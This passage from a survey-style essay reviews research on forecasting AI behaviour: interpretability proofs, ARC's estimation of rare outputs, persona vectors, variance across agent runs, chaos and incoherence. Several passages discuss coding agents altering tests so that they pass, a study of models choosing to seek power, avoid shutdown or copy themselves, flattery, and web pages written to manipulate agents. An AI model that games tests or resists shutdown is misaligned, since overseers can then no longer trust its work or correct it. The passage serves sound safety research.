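One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn of 113. With frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The network adds the scores for five frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network. Deleting those five ruined its answers, while deleting the others slightly improved them.

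Later work found that this account does not fit every network. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights can lead training to a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza*). *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained the middle layer of such a network, which earlier accounts had described only by its results. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area of the rectangles approximates an integral that gives the trigonometric function the network needs.

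Finding the mechanism saved no computation overall. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a computer can check all of the network's answers in a moment, and people took far longer to find the mechanism. A shortcut matters more when there are too many inputs to try.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much a known mechanism shortens a proof about a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They all work in much the same way, using attention, which sets how much each token influences a transformer's output. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number,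 then copy the one that receives the most.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses a mathematical property of transformers this simple, which is that mixing more different numbers into a row can't cause an error that simpler rows would not reveal. To check the row 5, 40, 17, 23, it is enough to check rows that keep 40 as the largest number and 23 in last place, and that fill the remaining places with at most one other number from the row, such as 17, 40, 17, 23. Still shorter proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers at all. They replace parts of the network with simple approximations suggested by its mechanism, and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, and four of them show the pattern:

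| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only rows with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick that relies on knowing which parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower, so it is a clear shortcut. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The guarantees also depend on how accurate the explanation is. Some proofs treat attention as a single pattern in which larger numbers get more. Among those of similar length, the guarantee is tighter for networks whose attention is closer to that pattern.

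However, running one of these networks on 10,000 random rows usually gives its accuracy to within about 0.06 of a percentage point, using less than a thousandth of the computation needed to try every row. This estimate is only very probably right, whereas the proof is certain, but it is usually good enough for the rate question.

Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations than for saving computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for grading any mechanistic explanation, because a more accurate and simpler explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried this on networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five objects. Using their explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes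 to try every input. The explanations in earlier papers on such networks had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee.

### Noise without structure

Gross and colleagues could not shorten their proofs further because of what they call structureless noise. One matrix determines how much attention each number gets. The pattern "larger numbers get more" accounts for nearly all of it, and the rest is small. But the matrix is a product of four others, and a proof that avoids multiplying them has to approximate each one separately and assume that the four leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices would show that the errors stay small, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation.

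The worst-case error in a calculation can be far larger than the likely error. Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. If their signs are random and independent, the total is usually about 1. It is reasonable to expect something near 1, but proving this requires a reason why the signs don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no such reason is short enough for a person to follow. They suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee and estimating the typical case instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has since made estimates of this kind central to its research.

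### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often it does something, at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computation. Averaging the network's outputs on $N$ random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by $N$. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, this is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a method using the weights can always match sampling's accuracy in the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network.

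Let $M$ be an architecture, meaning a network design whose weights $\theta$ are still open. Its input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, both random strings of bits. The conjecture is that for every $M$ there is an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ there is an explanation $e$ whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

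1. $G$ takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
2. Averaged over contexts, its squared error is no greater than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,e,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

3. $G$ is mechanistic.

The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. That would be possible if there were only one average to estimate, but an explanation of limited length can't list the averages for an enormous number of contexts.

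ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic method never relies on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a crude analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, out of $2^n$. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because nothing in the analysis shows that the other inputs are similar. The estimate could be 1 only if the explanation gave a reason why the output is always 1.

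The conjecture is compatible with irreducibility because the estimator is allowed as much time as sampling takes. It does not imply that the trajectory question can be answered faster than by running the network. If $x$ has only one possible value, the variance is zero and the estimate must be exact, but the estimator has enough time to run the network and read off the answer. One can also estimate an average well without a shortcut to any single case, as with gliders in the Game of Life.

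ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, which it expects trained networks to have. But the conjecture is only that a good explanation exists, and finding it could be hopeless. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, points out that most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Reading a network's weights would be useless if someone had scrambled them this way. ARC proposes to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms. A second version of the conjecture therefore requires that finding the explanation take at most a constant multiple of the time spent on training. This version accounts for the time needed to discover the mechanism, which the comparison of proofs leaves out.

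### Networks with random weights

ARC started with problems in which nothing has been trained, so there is no structure to discover. Examples are estimating the chance that all the output neurons of a one-layer network with random weights are active at once, and counting the ways to satisfy a random set of logical conditions. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that ARC's method roughly matches or beats sampling on several such problems, ignoring factors that grow slowly. The method is further behind sampling on the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of random zeros and ones.

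*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that clearly beats sampling at estimating a neural network's average output when the inputs follow a bell curve. The method does this without running any input through the network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

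The average output of a single ReLU neuron is easy to calculate. If the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling with a typical error of 1% would take about 21,000 draws. The method extends this calculation to whole layers by tracking statistics of each layer's values: their averages, how they vary together, and how far their joint distribution departs from a normal one. It calculates how these statistics change layer by layer until it reaches the output. Keeping more statistics makes the answer more accurate but takes more computation.

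Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

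The main weakness of these methods is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of layers to width, raised to a power that increases with the number of statistics tracked. ARC admitted that its own methods "break down as the depth grows" and set up a public contest with the company AIcrowd to find better ones. The networks in the first main phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best entries in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

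jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's digest written with help from a language model, gives more detail. Many strong entries ran the network on inputs that they had carefully arranged to cover all directions evenly, in place of random ones. One team's improved weight-based method cut the error of the standard one by 77%. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly arranged inputs, though it used far less computation. jamesrahenry also compared a basic weight-based method with plain sampling at equal computation. At the contest's width and depth they were about even. The depth at which sampling caught up rose from under 24 layers for networks 64 neurons wide to 48 or more for networks 1,024 neurons wide.

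For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give weight-based methods a better chance. These networks have the same ratio of depth to width, 1/64, as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues did well. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes 25 ideas that failed and a weight-based estimator that ranked about tenth while using a quarter of the allowed computation. So even for random networks, neither analyzing the weights nor running the network always takes less computation, and the ratio of depth to width seems to matter more than size.

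### Very rare outputs

Sampling is weakest when the behavior is rare. Ruling out a rate of one disaster in a million runs, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about three million runs without a disaster. When the true probability $p$ is below $1/N$, an estimate based on $N$ samples is worse than guessing zero, because its average squared error is about $p/N$, while the squared error from guessing zero is $p^2$.

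Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events by changing the last layer so that the output counted how often a value exceeded a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities of roughly one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. It beat the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.

Understanding could help even more if it showed that a rare event requires several independent conditions. ARC gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds independently in one in a million cases, the catastrophe happens once in $10^{18}$ cases. Nobody could run enough samples to see it, but about three million would be enough to estimate the three rates and multiply them. If the conditions tended to occur together, however, the true rate could be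 close to one in a million, and multiplying the rates would underestimate it by a factor of about a trillion. An explanation of the network would therefore have to establish that the conditions are independent.

The closest work on language models, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), estimated the chance that a small transformer would produce a particular unlikely token. One method extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. The other, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the token likely, then corrected for having sampled them too often. According to the summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods with access to the model's internals beat naive sampling. The best of them was importance sampling, which is a better way of running the network on many inputs.

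### Trained networks

ARC's method easily handles the random MLPs with four hidden layers, which have 327,680 weights, but it has so far failed on some trained networks with a few hundred weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that have learned simple tasks. One family takes a sequence of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten weights and picks the second largest of two numbers, which is just the smaller one. It divides the possible input pairs into six regions, and in each region its decision depends on the first number times one constant minus the second number times another. It is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the constants differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when its inputs are almost equal. The error rate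 calculated from the geometry of these regions is about one in 13,000, which matches the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

This kind of case-by-case analysis doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the row. For a network with 32 weights and rows of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights, handles rows of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 internal neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. This was enough to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it did not give a good estimate of the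 trained network's accuracy, because most of the other neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and small errors in the approximations add up.

A laptop can run this network on 10,000 random rows almost instantly and estimate its accuracy to within about half a percentage point. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match this from the weights. In this small example, people know all 432 weights and understand part of the mechanism, but running the network still takes less computation than working out its accuracy from the weights.

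According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training makes the problem harder because it can make particular complicated dependencies among neurons important, whereas in random networks the method can safely ignore most of them. ARC hopes to give the method "advice" about which dependencies to track, updated at each step of training. It has made progress on two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the second layer. But Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

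Nobody has come close to doing this for a large language model. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the example of math problems generated from a simple formula. Testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on them shows that it solves most, but nobody can predict its success rate by analyzing how the model works. Christiano thinks an explanation very probably exists, because people have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of a computation in mathematics and physics. But he thinks it less than 50% likely that finding explanations for networks is not much harder than training them, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The track record in mathematics is weaker evidence than it looks, since mathematicians can choose which phenomena to study and may favor those that have explanations.

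### Interference weights

Some of a trained network's detail may not need explaining. A network often represents more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions to store them in, which researchers call superposition. For example, five features can be stored in two dimensions as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is active, reading off all five gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbors and −0.81 for each of the two on the far side. Of the 25 connections between input and output features, only the five that link each feature to itself are useful. The other twenty exist because the arrows have to share the space.

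In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine these side effects. Interference weights are real connections, but they don't improve the network's performance and may harm it. When the researchers trained two copies of a small network from different random starts, the useful connections matched, but the interference weights were unrelated. An explanation that left out the interference weights could be much shorter. The researchers suggest that whether we can explain a whole model, rather than only its response to one particular input, may depend on whether we can ignore these weights.

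Interference weights are hard to tell apart from useful ones. In realistic cases their sizes overlap, so one can't just discard every weight below some size. The principled tests, such as removing one connection at a time and measuring the harm, require going through every pair of features. Ten million features make $10^{14}$ pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that they may eventually need billions of features. They found rules of thumb that take less computation and worked fairly well in a small network, but they ask readers to treat all their findings as preliminary.

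Whether interference can be safely ignored probably depends on the question. For the rate question over ordinary inputs, small side effects that point in random directions may cancel out, as the 10,000 small errors did. But they may be crucial for the universal question, because an attacker can look for the one input on which thousands of side effects all push the same way. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think interference probably matters much less than the useful weights for whether a model is aligned.

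### From one pass to a long run

All these measurements concern running a network once on inputs from a simple, fully specified source, such as random numbers. A coding agent's inputs are projects, error messages and web pages, and no formula describes how often each occurs. Winer proposes learning about the environment by sampling and reasoning mechanistically only about the network, since nothing has optimized the environment to mislead its observers. A web page written to manipulate an agent would be an exception. ARC has spent little time on this part of the problem.

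An agent's loop adds another difficulty. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and writes 500 tokens for each, the network runs 100,000 times, and each run depends on the earlier ones. Together, these runs form one very deep network that reuses the same weights. ARC's method for random networks already had trouble with depth. ARC also expects recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at every step, to be much harder than plain ones, partly because they can act as universal computers. The 432-weight network that ARC could not explain is recurrent and runs for only ten steps.

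A forecaster could estimate the chance of a bad action at a single step rather than over the whole run. Suppose an agent has a one in ten thousand chance of proposing to alter a test at each tool call, whatever happened earlier. The chance that it does so at least once in 200 calls is then about 2%. But the chance at each step probably depends on what happened earlier, such as how many honest repairs have failed. The forecaster would therefore need to know which states the agent tends to reach late in a run, and so far the only reliable way to find out is to run it.

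## Predicting agents from traits, statistics and other high-level descriptions

An agent may run its network 100,000 times in one task, which is too many steps for anyone to follow, but a few broad facts about the agent might still be enough to predict its behavior well. In the same way, someone who knows that a colleague is careless and behind schedule can guess that the colleague will skip the tests, without knowing anything about the colleague's neurons. For a coding agent, the broad facts could be a measurement from inside its network, a statistic from earlier runs, or a judgment about what it is trying to achieve.

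### Traits as directions inside a network

As a network processes a token, each layer produces thousands of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Representation engineering looks for directions in this space that match concepts people can name, such as honesty. It works from the top down, an approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to tracing circuits. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are directions for character traits.

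*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find one. The procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. It collects the activations that go with the trait and those that go with its absence, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) when the model flattered the user and (1, 1) when it didn't. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A new activation of (2.5, 4) is then three quarters of the way from "not flattering" to "flattering". Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations pushes the model toward the trait, and subtracting one pushes it away. The textbook also describes ten such vectors, one for each end of the five scales in a standard model of human personality, which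 researchers combined by simple arithmetic.

A reading taken with this method while the model processes a request may show how it is about to respond. Comparing the average readings before and after further training may show that the training has changed the model's character, which could warn a developer before any bad output appears. According to the textbook, further training can cause such unwanted changes.

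A direction that steers a model may still be a poor basis for forecasting its behavior. Pushing the model along the direction can change what it does even if the direction is only one of many causes, but a forecast fails if the other causes matter more. The direction found also depends on the examples used to find it. A direction taken from text in which a model plays a dishonest character may not be the one that changes when a coding agent quietly edits a test. And because networks store more features than they have dimensions, a reading for one trait can pick up traces of others. A reading that tracks a trait over many prompts would help with the rate question. To forecast a single run, the programmer would also need to know how often a high reading comes before an altered test, and how often a test changes while the reading stays low.

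### A law for repetition loops

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, especially at a low temperature. The temperature is a setting that controls how often the sampler departs from the most likely token. A network gives every token a score, called a logit, and the sampler divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the chance of leaving a loop then follows the same law as a particle escaping from a well. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the repeated token's score and its best competitor's, and $m$ is the number of competitors at that gap, the chance of escape in one repetition at low temperatures is about

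$$m\,e^{-\Delta/T}$$

With one competitor and a gap of 5, this is about 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 0.005% at a temperature of 0.5.

The gap grows as the phrase repeats and then levels off. Farid described each loop by three numbers (the gap at the start, the gap at the end and the speed of the change) and added one number for each model. Farid used these numbers to predict the temperature at which the model has an even chance of escaping within a given number of repetitions. The predictions were typically within 9% to 25% of the temperature computed from all the scores at every step.

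This is a coarse law in a real language model, since it ignores nearly everything about the text. The result is modest, because Farid tested it on GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small, old models, and because the three numbers can be measured only once the model is in the loop. Farid also built three controllers from the analysis. They removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

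### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A company can test an agent on a thousand requests before releasing it to customers who will send millions. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from small tests how a model would behave at that larger scale. Recording only whether a behavior occurred wastes information, because a request that produced a refusal may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing something else. They therefore measured this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each request. Measuring it for a particular output takes only one pass through the network, since the network gives the probability of every token.

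Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The worst of 100,000 requests should have a probability near $Q(100{,}000)$, which nobody can measure with a thousand requests. Jones and colleagues relied on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It suggests that, for large $n$, a transformed version of $Q(n)$ lies on a straight line:

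$$\psi_n = -\log(-\log Q(n)), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in $n$ divides the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. If the top request in 100 has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the top one in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the method predicts $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 requests and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000.

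They tested this with 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

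| Forecast | Line through the top scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: probability for the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of requests above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
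| Misaligned choices: share of instructions above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses accounts for much of the average. The method also erred on the safer side more often than the bell curve, underestimating the worst request 34% of the time compared with 72%. A forecast within a factor of ten is useful to a company deciding whether to expect one bad output or a thousand.

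Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is dangerous, because small chances add up over many requests.

The forecast depends on the line continuing. Suppose an agent alters tests whenever a file contains a particular phrase, and one project in 50,000 contains that phrase. A sample of 1,000 projects would probably not include one, so the ten highest scores would not reflect the behavior. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, and the study extended its forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000. So the method can help with the rate question, but it can't answer the universal question.

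Sampling would also take more compute for agents. When no single output defined the behavior, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million in all. For a coding agent, each response would be a whole run of up to hundreds of tool calls.

### The same agent, run again

Earlier runs of an agent predict later ones only as well as the agent is consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general office and research tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They scored an agent's consistency on each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

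Consistency was low for all the models and differed little between models released two years apart. Agents mostly chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, so a forecaster who had watched earlier runs could probably predict which tools an agent would use, but not when. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can do a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so some of the variation comes from ordinary sampling.

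After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their true success rate, but on the office and research tasks, they were not noticeably better than earlier models at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a better guide to its average success rate than to whether a particular run succeeded.

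An agent's results vary between runs much more on some tasks than on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. The standard deviation of its score was 0.007 on the median task and 0.350 on the tasks that varied. On an identical set of 50 tasks, the share that varied ranged from 18% to 46% across models. A company could therefore run its tasks a few times, trust the agent with those it passes consistently and give the rest to a person. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications, where runs can diverge at more points.

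Measuring small differences in success rates takes many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of six agent configurations ten times on 500 coding tasks. They calculated that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

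### How a rounding error becomes a different run

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that coding agents' repeated runs on the same task diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, even at temperature zero. For one agent at its default temperature, the median run first differed at the fifth token. The differences then spread to tool calls, their results and sometimes the whole approach to the problem. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests that agents given clear instructions may still vary because they choose different plans. If that is right, a forecaster could learn a lot by looking at the plan a few steps into a run.

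At temperature zero, the first difference between completions of the same prompt usually starts as a rounding error. An ordinary server gave 80 different completions when sent one prompt 1,000 times, before Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for SGLang, another widely used server program.

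Rounding doesn't change most tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of two answers diverging. On one machine configuration, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word and the answers continued differently from there.

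Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a competition mathematics test, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight model varied across the 12 combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points when the arithmetic used a common 16-bit format. The accuracy did not vary in a 32-bit format. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On 500 other problems, the same model's individual answers changed, but its accuracy varied by only about one point.

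Two other experiments tested how a small disturbance travels through the network. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed a model's input in steps near the limit of the computer's precision. Most steps left the final layer unchanged, but a few caused a sudden jump. Larger changes to the input had effects larger than the rounding noise. When two tokens were almost tied, which one scored higher changed between neighboring points about 16% of the time.

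In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly disturbed the encoded prompt of a model with 1.5 billion weights, decoded greedily, and followed the pair of runs. In about nine-tenths of the pairs, both runs chose the same tokens for a while, then separated quickly once one token differed. Before that point, the difference between their activations could even shrink.

### Whether chaos sets a horizon

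Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that chaos limits how far ahead any AI system can predict, including its predictions about itself. In a chaotic system a small error grows exponentially at a rate $\lambda$, called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecaster knows the starting state to within $\varepsilon$ and can tolerate an error of $\delta$, the forecast stays useful for

$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

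steps, where $C$ is a constant. The logarithm makes precision a poor remedy. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta$ and $C$ equal to 1, knowing the start to one part in a million gives 138 steps. Knowing it to one part in a million million gives only 276. This is standard mathematics and a good description of weather forecasting.

Ganguly adds language models as an example, since their output may drift as errors accumulate, but calls this "illustrative rather than empirical". The formula requires a value for $\lambda$, and Farid notes that nobody has measured one for text generation. It also requires errors to grow smoothly, but Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves fitted their pairs of runs poorly. They recommend measuring the number of tokens before the first difference instead. Choosing a token is a kind of rounding, so the difference between two runs has no effect on the text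 while both choose the same tokens, and becomes large as soon as they choose different ones.

Strict chaos does appear when researchers remove this step. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a loop that feeds a continuous signal back into the model instead of a chosen token. In one map of its settings, the loop was chaotic in about 30% of cases, and in those cases rounding alone made runs impossible to reproduce. Agents in use feed back tokens, so this result doesn't carry over to them directly.

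A simpler objection to a horizon for agents is that the forecaster's uncertainty about the starting state, $\varepsilon$ in Ganguly's formula, can be zero for a program on a computer. An exact copy can then repeat a run of any length without growing error. The horizon returns when something in the environment is chaotic and unknown, such as the weather or a market the agent trades in.

Ganguly also claims that no agent can work out its own horizon. The argument is a sketch and, like the results based on Rice's theorem, addresses only the general problem, in which the agent must do this for every possible deterministic environment. An agent could still measure how long its forecasts of one environment stay accurate.

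Chaos would also leave some questions answerable. We can forecast that next July will be warmer than next January in Paris, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

### Whether failures become more erratic

Suppose an agent fails a task in three runs out of ten. A forecaster would like to know if a consistent cause lies behind the failures or only chance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the error into two parts. Bias is the error of the agent's average behavior, and variance is the scatter of its runs around that average:

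$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If the agent's code passes an automated test in seven runs of ten, the target is 1 and the average is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the total error is 0.3, and the incoherence is 0.21/0.3 = 0.7.

"The Hot Mess of AI" tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, collecting at least 30 answers per question. On tasks that led models to reason longer or take more actions, a larger share of the error came from variance between answers. The paper concludes that advanced AI's failures may be more like industrial accidents than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

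In the example, incoherence equals the pass rate, as it always does for a single pass-or-fail test, so a model that fails every time is perfectly "coherent" even though it may just lack the skill and not be pursuing anything. The comparison within tasks is better evidence. For each coding task, Hägele and colleagues separated the runs with many actions from those with few. The two groups had similar scores, but the longer runs were more incoherent, meaning their failures were more scattered across tests. But this doesn't show that length causes the scatter. Allowing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all but one, so perhaps runs become long when something has already gone wrong.

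Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks learned which point to aim for more quickly than they learned to keep moving toward it.

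The tasks leave out the coding agent's most troubling failure, which is altering tests to make them pass. Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals in their tasks were not badly specified, and they worry that with badly specified goals, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. An instruction to make tests pass is badly specified because an agent can satisfy it by altering the tests. If models learned in training that altering tests is rewarded, better models might do it more reliably.

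Averaging can reduce scatter when a task can be repeated safely. When the researchers averaged several answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging can't help once an agent has done something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

### Predicting from goals and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system. A physicist can calculate what it will do from its physical state. Someone who sets an alarm clock expects it to ring because it was designed to, without knowing how it works inside. For people, animals and chess programs, we usually ask what the system wants and believes, and expect it to do what makes sense given both. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and it is judged by how well it predicts. Jenner's forecast that AlphaZero will win is an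 example of the intentional stance.

Measurements of agents show where such predictions work. A system that pursues a goal should get around obstacles, and Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents performed nearly as well when the researchers made tools fail at random a fifth of the time and, in other tests, when they renamed fields and changed date formats. A sensible person would treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request, but many models did worse when requests were reworded. The effect of rewording varied widely between models, although the newest ones did somewhat better.

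People using the intentional stance also assume that an agent that can do a hard task can do a similar, easier one. Nguyen points out that models able to solve research-level mathematics have made elementary mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

Goals therefore predict how a run ends better than they predict its steps, and they probably predict best when the task is short and easy for the model. Choosing the right goal is harder. In most projects, an agent that wants to fix the code will make the same edits as one that wants the tests to pass. Their behavior differs only when the code is hard to fix properly, so a programmer learns almost nothing about which goal explains the edits by watching a hundred easy repairs.

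### The emergent abilities debate

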